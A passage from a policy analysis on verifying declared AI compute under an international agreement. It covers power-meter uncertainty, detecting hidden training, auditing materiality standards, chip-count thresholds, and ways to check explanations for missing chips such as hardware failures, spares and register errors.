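Little published evidence supports an error as low as 3%. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites Nvidia documentation suggesting that power readings from a chip's own sensors are accurate to within about 5%, and a separate study that confirmed this. However, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) observe in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the documented 5% applies to much older generations of chip. They found no published accuracy figure for the energy counter on the A100, the chip they tested. Inspectors would prefer an external meter anyway, because the operator controls whatever is inside the chip. An external meter has its own calibration error and may also count power lost in conversion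 or used for cooling.

Most of the uncertainty arises when analysts convert metered energy into an estimate of computation. Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to work out from the outside how fast a chip is computing. A chip can run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the code. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the energy an A100 used per operation and found that the highest figure was about 25 times the lowest. Much of this variation came from the number format, and when they held the format fixed, the highest figure was only about twice the lowest.

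They then asked how much hidden work a perfect meter would fail to rule out if the operator were trying to conceal that work. With the declared number format confirmed, the answer was between 0.41 and 1.16 times the maximum work the chip could do in that format. They demonstrated the lower value in an experiment, while the upper one is a theoretical worst case that may not be achievable. The upper value can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

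Additional checks lower the worst case, but they depend on conditions that inspectors cannot yet meet. Rerunning the declared jobs on trusted hardware would reduce it to about 0.34 if inspectors could also observe the chip's clock speed. No method of observing clock speed is ready to deploy, and without one the worst case stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues reach 0.059 with every further check and assumption in place, including limits on the kind of work the operator might be hiding. These results are for one model of chip, and Kimpson and colleagues do not extend them to a whole facility. If the 0.059 fraction held across the hypothetical site, it would come to about 4 million GPU-hours a month, close to the tolerance from the simple example.

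The analysis also explains why more months of data might not help. Noise in the meter averages out over time, but the operator can partly choose how much energy each operation uses, so this behaves like a systematic error. The 3% in the example therefore applies at best to an honest operator.

Results are much better when researchers look for the pattern of training in the power signal instead of adding up the total. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 and fitted a model to recordings of permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training he had tried to disguise. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

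At one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 8 million false alarms over a month's 72 million chip-hours. That rate is based on a single event, so the true rate could be much lower. Still, inspectors could not follow up each alarm and would have to look for many chips raising alarms together. The method also needs trustworthy recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson tested it with corrupted recordings, it could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work.

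The alternative is to meter the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated data and detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, at a 1% false alarm rate. Neither experiment produces a GPU-hour total, so this kind of test would suit a ban on unapproved training better than a cap on all computing.

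An inspectorate that allows for all this uncertainty may penalise honest operators. Baker and colleagues describe one approach, which is to assume that every declared job ran very efficiently, so that a party cannot gain spare chip-hours by running jobs more efficiently than estimated. An honest company with mediocre code would then be unable to account for all its chip-hours. They suggest basing the assumption on the efficiency that operators achieve in practice and giving technical help to those who fall short.

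### Whether a published tolerance permits cheating

If an agreement allows gaps of up to 7.4% without inquiry, a party could treat 7.4% as its allowance. The IAEA calls the nuclear version of this "diversion into MUF", in which an operator removes material without falsifying the plant's records and relies on σ being large enough to mask the loss. The agency accepts that the probability of detection is low where measurements are poor or the plant is very large.

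Keeping the threshold secret would not be a good solution. Parties would want to know in advance what counts as a discrepancy, partly to protect themselves from arbitrary accusations, and an operator with its own meters could probably estimate the threshold anyway.

A party that hides close to the full allowance risks exceeding it, because measurement error is added to the amount hidden. If the errors were random, a party that hid 7% in a month would exceed the 7.4% threshold about 45% of the time. To keep its monthly risk to 10%, it could hide only about 3.3%. The error is less of a deterrent if the operator can predict it, for example because it knows that the inspectors' meter reads low.

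Cumulative tests reduce the allowance further. The IAEA adds up MUF over successive periods and looks for trends. At the hypothetical site, a party that used the full monthly tolerance would gain about 44 million GPU-hours in a year. A test on the annual total with the same false alarm probability would raise an alarm at about 13 million, again assuming independent errors. Simulations by Kimpson and colleagues show a similar effect over shorter periods. The most effective disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day they caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Inspectors would need both short and long tests, since a daily balance is better at catching a sudden large run and an annual balance is better at catching a small, steady excess.

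Random timing makes it harder to prepare for a check. Baker and colleagues propose measuring either at random moments or so often that an operator could not practically slow its chips before each reading. At nuclear fuel plants, the IAEA combines random inspections at short notice with mailbox declarations. Plant operators send their operating data to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, before they know whether inspectors will come to check that day's entries. Data-centre operators could submit their workload logs in the same way. Otherwise, they could wait to see which hours the inspectors had chosen and adjust the logs to fit.

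A party hiding a run also has to evade other kinds of measurement. Inspectors can compare the energy total with the chip count and the results of rerun jobs, and Baker and colleagues would add network taps and interviews with staff. If three independent checks each had an even chance of exposing a hidden run, it would escape all of them one time in eight. False alarms would accumulate too. If each check had a 1% false alarm rate, at least one would go off in about 3% of honest cases. Inspectors could respond to a single alarm with a routine question and save more intrusive steps for cases where two checks raise alarms, which would happen in about 3 in 10,000 honest cases. These figures hold only if the checks are independent, and two checks that both rely on the operator's workload log are not.

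## How large a difference must be to matter

The 4% excess in computing at the hypothetical data centre could easily be measurement error, but if it is real, it amounts to 2 million GPU-hours, enough for about seven banned training runs. Inspectors can be certain that a single chip is missing, yet its loss makes almost no difference. Financial auditors judge the importance of an error, which they call materiality, separately from the precision of the measurement.

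### Materiality in a financial audit

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside auditor checks them. Auditors in many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, publishes British editions.

Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), a misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the financial statements. To set a threshold, auditors often start with a percentage of a benchmark, such as 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer or 1% of revenue for a non-profit. They set a lower threshold for items that readers watch closely, such as managers' pay, and they revise the thresholds if they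 learn something new during the audit.

A manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $20 million might have a materiality level of $1 million. If its auditors looked only for errors above that size, they could miss four errors of $300,000 each, which together exceed it. To avoid this, they plan their work around a smaller amount, called performance materiality. They choose this amount without a set formula, based partly on the number and type of errors they found in earlier years.

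The main users of a compute declaration would be other governments, which would rely on it when deciding whether to keep limiting their own AI development. A discrepancy would be material if it could reasonably change that decision. Under ISA 320, auditors consider the common needs of users as a group and disregard needs particular to individual users. That would be difficult in an agreement led by the United States and China, because each would be checking mainly on the other. The materiality level would probably have to satisfy whichever was more suspicious.

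### Keeping a list of small errors

Auditors keep track of errors even when they are below the materiality level. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), they list every error unless it is "clearly trivial", meaning that it is of a wholly smaller order of magnitude than the materiality level and is inconsequential whatever its nature or cause. If there is any doubt, the error goes on the list. Auditors then ask management to correct every listed error. If management refuses, the auditors must find out why, since the reason may reveal a bias in the company's accounting.

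Auditors also reconsider their plan if the list's total approaches the materiality level, because errors they have not found could push it over. They do so too if an error seems likely to have others like it, for example because an internal control failed. Small errors left uncorrected from earlier years may add up to a material amount.

At a data centre, a mistyped digit in a serial number is usually clearly trivial if the chip is there for the inspector to see. Inspectors should list a missing chip even if nobody would start an inquiry over it, because after several inspections they might find that most of the missing chips came from one supplier or one hall.

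Auditors are also wary of letting errors cancel out. If a company overstates its revenue by a material amount, its accounts are wrong even if it overstates its expenses equally and reports the correct profit. Inspectors should be just as careful with a party that is missing 600 chips at one site and has 600 unregistered chips at another. The national total is correct, but inspectors can tell only from the serial numbers whether the unregistered chips are the missing ones.

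### Estimating the total from a sample

ISA 450 distinguishes three kinds of misstatement. A factual misstatement is one about which there is no doubt. A projected misstatement is the auditor's best estimate of the errors in a whole population, based on those found in a sample. A judgmental misstatement arises when the auditor considers management's judgement unreasonable. An operator's implausible assumption about how efficiently its code runs would probably count as judgmental.

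Suppose that inspectors had begun with a random sample of 460 chips instead of scanning the whole building, and that two of them did not match the register. Those two are factual misstatements. The projection for the site is

$$\frac{2}{460} \times 100{,}000 \approx 435$$

An estimate based on two mismatches is very rough, so the inspectors would also want an upper limit. They can ask how many mismatches the building could contain and still have a 5% chance of producing two or fewer in the sample. If λ is the number they would expect in the sample, the Poisson distribution for rare events gives

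$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right) = 0.05$$

The solution is λ ≈ 6.3, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 1,370 missing chips in the whole building. The full scan found 600 missing, well within that limit. Even with no mismatches, a sample of this size would have an upper limit of about 650, so it would not rule out a gap as large as the real one.

At this point an auditor may ask management to examine the whole class of items, find the cause of the errors and correct the records. The auditor must then test again to see whether any remain. Inspectors could likewise ask the operator to rescan the building, then draw a fresh sample themselves so that they don't have to rely on the operator's results. The operator would do most of the work, which seems fair because it keeps the register.

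If inspectors recognised a dummy chip only half the time, the estimate would double to 870 and the upper limit to about 2,740.

### Why a percentage is only a first step

The best-known warning against relying on percentages is *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The bulletin gives the views of the SEC's staff and is not a binding rule. It begins with a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor both decide that this is immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%.

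The staff disagree. They accept 5% as an initial rule of thumb but write that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". An error below 5% may be material because of its effect on the accounts. Several of their examples of such errors have plausible counterparts in compute.

| A small accounting error may be material if it... | Possible counterpart in a compute declaration |
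|---|---|
| turns a loss into a profit | makes a training run over the limit appear to be under it |
| masks a change in a trend | hides growth in a site's capacity |
| concerns an important part of the business | involves the one cluster built for large training runs |
| conceals an unlawful transaction | hides an unapproved shipment of chips |

Errors near a legal limit need particular care. Lifland gives the example of a 10% cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to AI research and development. A company that logged 50 million GPU-hours, including 4.9 million for research and development, would report a share of 9.8%. If it had failed to log another 200,000 hours of research and development, its true share would be 10.2%. Omitting 0.4% of its total compute would make the company appear to comply when it had exceeded the cap.

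Intent may also be significant evidence that a misstatement is material, according to the SEC staff, though it does not make the misstatement material. Managers who deliberately alter a figure to reach a profit target presumably believe that investors will care about the difference. The staff add that investors would generally consider it significant if managers misstated earnings by just under a percentage threshold. The same reasoning would help inspectors deal with a party that deliberately misreports its compute up to a published tolerance. If the gap between its declared and observed compute was just below the 7.4% that triggers an inquiry month after month, inspectors could treat the pattern as material even though no single month's gap was.

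A deliberate misstatement can be unlawful in the United States even if it is immaterial, because companies have a separate duty to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail". Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission judge what is reasonable by considering how the error arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the rule was. They do not expect companies to spend large sums correcting small mistakes made in the normal course of business. An AI agreement could include a similar duty to keep honest records. Knowingly entering a false serial number would then breach the agreement even if only one chip was involved, but a clerk's typing mistake would not.

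Flexible judgement can also favour the company. Managers have often argued that an error well above 5% of earnings was immaterial because profits were unusually low that year, and the SEC has generally deferred to them. Inspectors would hear similar arguments from operators, so an agreement should probably let circumstances lower the materiality level but not raise it.

Accountants tolerate larger deviations in items that are hard to measure, such as the likely cost of a lawsuit, but this seems wrong for compute. Two million hidden GPU-hours would be just as dangerous however poor the meters were. Inspectors should hesitate to accuse anyone over a 4% gap that their own meters may have caused, but they should measure again with better methods rather than declare the gap immaterial.

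### Absolute limits on compute

Percentages make sense for company accounts because an error of $1 million matters less to a large company than to a small one. But the danger from hidden chips depends on how many there are, whatever the size of the site they came from. Scher and colleagues think the same is true of the world's stock of chips, where the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total.

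If each of the 600 missing chips can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, then in six months (about 1.58 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds) they could perform

$$600 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 1.58 \times 10^{7} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. That is nearly four times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. It is also close to the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations that Scher and colleagues give for training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. The chips would reach the ban level in about seven weeks, or in just under three weeks with the faster 8-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume.

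Under a 5% rule, 5,000 chips could go missing from this site without triggering an inquiry, and at 40% utilisation they could complete a banned run in six days. At a site ten times larger, the rule would allow 50,000 chips to go missing.

How many missing chips matter depends on what the agreement limits. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. These laws use the thresholds to decide which models deserve closer attention. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute thresholds as among the best options available for identifying potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. The MIRI draft uses much lower thresholds to ban training, and would also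 ban further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

| Limit (operations) | Source of the limit | H100s needed to reach it in six months | Share of a 100,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | MIRI draft, further training of existing models | 16 | 0.016% |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | MIRI draft, new training | 160 | 0.16% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | 1,600 | 1.6% |
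| 10<sup>26</sup> | California's SB 53 | 16,000 | 16% |

The figures again assume 40% utilisation. An agreement that limited training to 10<sup>26</sup> operations could allow a 1% shortage at this site without much risk, because the 1,000 missing chips would need about eight years to reach the limit. A 1% tolerance would be useless at the MIRI draft's levels.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems (2025)* asked specialists for their views on 98 statements and found them divided on what role training compute thresholds should play. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends low limits on the grounds that nobody knows how many operations it takes to reach dangerous capabilities. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it also means that any judgment about how much a missing chip matters is partly a guess.

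The draft by Scher and colleagues would also require any cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on jobs together or have a fast enough network connection between them. Owners could keep smaller sets elsewhere, as long as they did not combine them into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring.

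The draft allows at most 16 H100-equivalents in one unmonitored place. It does not allow a party to lose 16 chips from a monitored one, but the number is still a natural benchmark for whether a discrepancy matters. A party that cannot account for 17 H100s could have enough hardware for a cluster that it must declare, even though 17 chips are only 0.017% of the hypothetical site.

Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s could perform enough operations in two years to reach the level at which its ban starts. The 16-chip limit can look far too strict when compared with the largest training runs known in 2025, but those used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is 500 times that level and would take 16 H100s roughly 2,000 years. The limit might even have to fall if the operations needed for a given capability keep dropping by a factor of three each year, because a cluster of five or six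 chips would then be as capable after one year as 16 are now. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible lower limit. Their draft would let the head of the technical body change the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

Missing chips can also add up across sites, a problem that performance materiality addresses. A party that lost 15 chips at each of 500 sites would be missing 7,500, even though no site had reached the limit of 16. A limit like this should therefore apply to the total number of chips a party cannot account for. Inspectors would then have to look for even smaller losses at each site, which is another reason to scan every chip instead of a sample.

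### Error, fraud and the auditor's response

Auditors separate fraud from error by intent. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), a national edition of the international standard, defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. Auditors are concerned with whether fraud has made the financial statements materially wrong, and do not decide whether it has occurred in the legal sense.

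The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies that report by calendar year, the first audits under it will cover 2027. The IAASB wanted clearer responsibilities, a stronger response to risk and more openness in auditors' reports. The FRC (2026) published revisions in April to align the UK's standard with the IAASB's.

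Fraud is harder to find than error because someone is trying to hide it. The risk of missing it is greatest when managers are responsible, since they can alter records or override the controls that restrain other employees. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, procedures that detect error well may not detect fraud. Auditors must therefore make some of their checks unpredictable and not favour evidence that supports management's account over evidence that contradicts it.

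Auditors who suspect fraud look beyond the misstatement itself. They question managers at a suitable level and, where appropriate, the people who oversee them, such as the board. They also assess any investigation or remedy the company has begun. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, they decide whether they need further checks and legal reports, and consider whether it affects earlier years' audits.

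If auditors find a misstatement due to fraud, they must also reconsider how far they can trust management's statements and the evidence they have already collected. This is the biggest practical difference from an ordinary error. Even a small fraud can cast doubt on unrelated documents, because the same people may have prepared them. If the auditors cannot tell whether fraud has made the accounts materially wrong, they must consider how this affects their published opinion. In exceptional cases they may resign, and the law may require them to report to the authorities.

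If the two mismatches in the sample of 460 chips arose because a clerk had swapped two digits in each serial number, the inspectors could correct the register and check whether the clerk had made other mistakes. If the mismatches were instead two dummy boards with counterfeit labels, the projection would still be 435, but the inspectors would have little reason to trust it, because someone capable of making a convincing dummy might have made others that the inspectors had failed to recognise. They would need to scan and physically test every chip, re-examine earlier registers and check the workload logs against evidence that the operator did not control.

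Inspectors might not have to prove the purpose of everything they find. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any unauthorised AI development above the training limits is presumed to be aimed at creating superintelligence. That presumption would cover a hidden training run but not a false register, so inspectors would still need evidence to tell whether a wrong label was deliberate or careless.

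### Where auditing is a poor guide

Companies pay their own auditors, so the auditors have a reason not to offend them. An international inspectorate would not depend on fees from the data centres it visits, but it would not be fully independent either. Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council would provide the budget, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could also recall the technical body's head. The United States and China, the two most important subjects of inspection, would therefore control the inspectorate's money and leadership, at least initially.

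Auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty. Investors can accept this because they can spread their money across many companies and sue over a false statement. Scher and colleagues believe that a single secret project to build superintelligence, anywhere, could be catastrophic, so they would accept much less risk of missing one. Inspectors cannot achieve certainty either, but they can borrow a rule from the auditing standard, under which the limits of an audit do not justify settling for "less than persuasive" evidence.

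Auditors rarely face a state as their adversary. A company that forges its records has to worry about courts, regulators and the police. A government that hides chips may control all three, and it can use its intelligence services to produce false documents or coach witnesses. An auditor who loses trust in a client can resign, which warns investors. Inspectors who withdrew from a country they suspected would give it more freedom to cheat. Instead, they could report to the other parties that they could not verify the declaration, which would be their equivalent of an adverse opinion.

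Correction also achieves less in an AI agreement than in financial accounting. When a company fixes its accounts, investors get the number they should have had. If a party returns 600 chips after six months and corrects its register, the declaration is accurate again, but any model trained on those chips still exists. Inspectors would therefore need to establish both where the chips had been and what they were used for.

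## Miscounted chips and failed hardware as explanations

A party that cannot find 600 chips will usually offer an innocent explanation, which may well be true. Clerks sometimes count the wrong thing, and hardware in large clusters fails every day. Inspectors can test these explanations because each one implies which serial numbers will be missing and what records should exist.

### Counting mistakes

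The word "chip" can refer to several things. Manufacturers seal one or more pieces of silicon, called dies, into a package. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two dies in one package. Packages sit on boards, boards go into servers, and servers go into racks. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip) on 32 boards in 16 servers. A clerk who counted boards as chips would understate that cluster by a factor of four. An agreement should therefore name the unit to be counted. The package is probably the best choice, because the number of packages stays the same when an operator moves boards between servers.

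Mistakes about units or deliveries often leave a gap whose size suggests the cause. A gap of 600 chips equals 75 eight-chip servers, so someone may have recorded a delivery of 75 servers twice. It does not equal a whole number of the 72-chip racks that Nvidia sells for its newer chips. The match is only a lead, because a party secretly removing chips from its own declared stock would also find it easiest to take whole servers.

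If a clerk enters a delivery twice, the register shows more chips than the site ever had. Software can catch this if both entries list the same serial numbers. The IAEA similarly prohibits two batches of nuclear material in the same accounting area from having the same identifier at the same time.

A misread serial number makes one registered chip seem to be missing and one unregistered chip seem to be present, usually with a nearly identical number. The total stays the same, so misreadings cannot explain a shortage of 600.

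### Spares and racks not in use

Operators install more chips than they assign to their main jobs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained on racks of 72 chips, with only 64 in each rack assigned to the job. The other eight ran lower-priority work and served as spares. The main training run used 6,144 chips, so it occupied 96 racks holding 6,912. A clerk who declared only the chips assigned to the run would leave out 768. An inspector who assumed 64 chips per rack would also undercount, missing 600 chips across 75 such racks.

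Other operators also keep spares. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-chip cluster in which three of the 63 servers were spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures.

Dean and Larsen propose that AI developers report spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use as "idle compute". Their example disclosure puts 7% of a company's compute in this category, which would be 7,000 chips at a site of 100,000. Idle chips should stay on the register, because an operator can switch them on at any time.

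A faulty chip can also disappear from the software while it is still in the rack. In two of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded, a server lost contact with one of its GPUs. Inspectors who collect serial numbers over the network would miss such a chip, so they should check its slot before recording it as missing.

### How often chips fail

The best-known failure data come from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, with 419 unexpected interruptions. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about 220 of them. For 100,000 chips over 30 days, the same rate gives

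$$220 \times \frac{100{,}000}{16{,}384} \times \frac{30}{54} \approx 750$$

On this figure, 600 missing chips would be less than a month's faults.

Meta's newer data show a lower rate of interruptions. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs to a server, that is about 860 a month for 100,000 chips. Faulty GPU processors and GPU memory accounted for 205 of 678 interruptions, or 30%, which would be about 260 a month for 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the lower rate to earlier work on specific faults and to the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. But they also write that a job with 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or 2,400 a month. So estimates from one company differ by nearly a factor of three.

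Scaling each cluster's record to 100,000 chips gives a wide range.

| Source | Chips | What it counts | Monthly number per 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | Training interruptions | 860 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | Unexpected interruptions | 1,420 |
| Lablup | 504 | Failures | 1,840 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 | Recoveries after a failure | 2,300 |
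| Cao and colleagues | 128 | Hardware incidents | 3,780 |

These counts include network faults and software bugs, and the smaller clusters had too few failures for a reliable rate. Failure rates also vary by type of chip. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s. Inspectors should therefore compare a site with its own past record for each type of chip, and use published rates only as a rough check.

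### From faults to missing chips

Most faults don't require replacing the chip. The cluster built by Cao and colleagues had 58 incidents in a year, and a reset fixed 50 of them. The other eight needed a new part, but only one of those parts was a GPU. At that rate of GPU replacement, 100,000 chips would need about 65 replacements a month. The estimate rests on a single failed GPU, and the team had removed weak chips before starting, so the true rate could be several times higher.

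Larger studies also find that many failures need no repair, though they disagree on the share. Kim and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance. The other, which covered 256 GPUs, estimated that a restart could resolve 73%. If these shares applied to the 750 monthly GPU faults, between 200 and 580 would need more than a restart. Some of those would need only a reset. All ten failures for which Lablup had an error code called for a restart, a GPU reset or a reboot.

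Inspectors also need to know how long a chip stays away. If an operator removes *r* chips a month and each is gone for *t* months, the number away at any one time is

$$N = r \times t$$

An operator that removed all 750 faulty chips each month would have 600 away at any given time if they were gone for an average of only 24 days. At 260 removals a month, the average absence would have to be 2.3 months, and at 65 it would have to be more than nine months. The operator's records should show both the removal rate and the length of absence, and they should match the repair company's records.

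Chips could plausibly be away for repair for a long time. *SIGMA* (2025), a study of a cluster with about 2,000 AI chips, found that the schedules of outside repair companies were the main limit on how quickly servers returned. One fault can also take several healthy chips out of the building if the operator sends away the whole server. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many cases needed repair by the vendor. If that rate applied to 12,500 eight-chip servers, 250 to 625 would fail each month, so having 75 away for repair would be unremarkable.

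Repairs do not always reduce the chip count. If a replacement arrives before the operator removes the dead chip, the total stays the same, although one serial number disappears and another appears. Failures can therefore explain a shortage only while slots are empty.

Chips also leave service because of age. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average. The model converts this to roughly 0.3 failures per chip per year, or about 2,500 a month for 100,000 chips. Titan ran from 2012 to 2019, so it is a weak guide to current hardware, but it suggests that a site's failure rate may rise as its chips age.

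### What each explanation should leave behind

| Explanation | What inspectors would find | Evidence that should exist |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery entered twice | Missing entries that all trace to one delivery | One delivery note and one invoice for two register entries |
| Misread serial number | One missing and one unregistered chip | The chip, with a number close to the registered one |
| Chips in transit | A missing group of chips | The carrier's papers and, within days, a receipt from the other site |
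| Chips away for repair | Empty slots or missing servers | A fault ticket, return paperwork and the vendor's record of receipt |
| Warranty swap | One missing and one unregistered chip | A vendor's record linking the old and new serial numbers |
| Spares or unused racks | Chips that appear in no job log | The chips, which inspectors can ask the operator to switch on |
| Scrapped chips | Missing chips, often all of one age | The dead units, or proof of destruction or sale |

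The operator's own paperwork is the weakest of this evidence because the operator can write it afterwards. Fault tickets are still useful if a system creates them automatically at the time. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied tickets from a ByteDance cluster. The tickets recorded the affected GPU, the type and time of the fault, and in some cases when staff closed the ticket. Only 41% concerned hardware, while 46% concerned software and the rest concerned the building or its environment. Inspectors should therefore check the fault type before accepting a ticket as the reason a chip left.

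A list of servers out of service is even weaker evidence. Lablup found that three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Some excluded servers had confirmed faults, while others were only slow or had made an operator cautious.

Operators may even remove chips that have not failed. Sun and colleagues built a system that warns of GPU failures before they happen, and in one deployment at ByteDance about 80% of its alerts proved correct. An operator that removed a chip after every alert would remove some healthy ones. It would have no failure records for those chips, but it should have records of the alerts.

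Evidence from outside the site is harder to fake. A repair company has its own reasons to log the serial number of a chip it receives, and inspectors can read the replacement's serial number themselves. Servers that return from repair should also have test records. Beam's developers, for example, ran every repaired server through a stress test of at least two hours before using it again. Inspectors would therefore have reason to question a claimed repair with no later test record.

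The best evidence for a claim of hardware failure is the failed chip itself, provided that it no longer works. Kim and colleagues point out that a memory error can end a training job yet leave the GPU usable without a reset. An operator could therefore produce a genuine error log for a chip and then run that chip somewhere else. Inspectors should test a sample of the chips that the operator describes as beyond repair.

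They can trace a random sample of the 600 explanations. If 60 were false, tracing 23 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one, by the IAEA's sampling formula. If only 16 were false, enough for a cluster at the MIRI draft's registration threshold, they would have to trace 81 for the same chance.

### Corrections, adjustments and losses

Once the party has an explanation for the discrepancy, it must change its register. Nuclear accounting uses separate entries for identified mistakes and unexplained differences.

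The IAEA defines a correction as an entry that fixes an identified mistake or reflects an improved measurement. It must identify the earlier entry it changes. An adjustment records a difference between the shipper's and the receiver's figures, or material unaccounted for. It makes the books match the inventory without giving a cause.

The operator of the hypothetical data centre might discover that it had entered a delivery of 600 chips twice. It would then file a correction cancelling the second entry, supported by the delivery note. If it found no cause for the shortfall, it would instead file an adjustment of minus 600. The register would read 99,400 in both cases, but after the adjustment 600 chips would still be missing.

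Inspectors should be willing to close a case after they have checked a correction, but an adjustment alone should never close one. They should also keep a running total of adjustments, because the next inspection will start from 99,400 and they would otherwise lose track of the loss. A party has an obvious motive to present an adjustment as a correction. Having to name the earlier entry makes this riskier, because inspectors can compare that entry with the supplier's record.

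The IAEA has another entry, coded LA, for material that a plant has lost. It covers theft and accidental loss, meaning an irretrievable and inadvertent loss in an operational accident. Operators must keep a record of what they did to find the cause and size of any accidental loss.

An agreement on chips should probably record accidents and theft under separate codes, because a stolen chip may still be running elsewhere, while one destroyed in a fire can't be. A party that reports a theft should have to produce a police report and the serial numbers, and the inspectorate could then circulate the numbers to other sites. A fire should leave debris for inspectors to examine.

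Two other IAEA entries would suit failed chips. "Retained waste" is material that a plant cannot currently recover and keeps in storage. It leaves the inventory but stays under safeguards. A "measured discard" is material the operator has measured and disposed of in a way that makes it unsuitable for further nuclear use. Broken chips kept on a shelf would resemble retained waste, and crushed chips would resemble a measured discard.

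### Rules for failed chips

The simplest rule would require operators to keep every failed chip until an inspector has seen it. If a site removed 200 chips a month and inspectors came every three months, up to 600 chips would be awaiting inspection. At the 2025 H100 price of roughly $31,000, these would have cost about $19 million new, or 0.6% of the cost of all the site's chips. The operator would also have to wait for replacements if the vendor wanted the failed chips back first. Inspectors could shorten the wait by checking returns at the vendor's repair centre, where they could see chips from many sites at once.

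For chips that will never return to service, the agreement could require destruction in front of an inspector. This would permanently settle what happened to them and spare an honest party the trouble Iraq had after destroying weapons without adequate records. But it would be expensive for chips that are merely old. Cao and colleagues found A100s selling second-hand for about $1,900 in March 2026, so an operator that had to destroy 100,000 of them would give up about $190 million. The agreement could instead let the operator sell them to another declared site, if both sides reported the transfer.

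Letting old chips go unrecorded would be a mistake. The 128 V100s in the second-hand cluster can together perform 16,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. By the MIRI draft's definition, that is 16.2 H100-equivalents, just above the draft's registration threshold. The cluster would cost about $22,000 to build at March 2026 prices, compared with $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025.

Operators would also need a deadline for reporting that a chip had left its slot. Under the MIRI draft's 90-day updates, 130 missing H100s could complete a banned training run of 280,000 GPU-hours before the next update. Finishing the same run within a one-week deadline would take nearly 1,700. The shorter deadline would add little burden if software filed the reports from the operator's fault tickets. However, staff would make more mistakes in a hurry, and penalties for honest late reports would have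 to be mild.

The draft requires 14 days' notice before any chip moves, so an operator would have to leave a broken server in place for two weeks or break the rule. Negotiators could exempt repairs at registered repair centres, but a party could then move chips quickly by falsely claiming they need repair. A cap on the number of chips away for repair at any one time would limit that risk.

### Surpluses and smuggled chips

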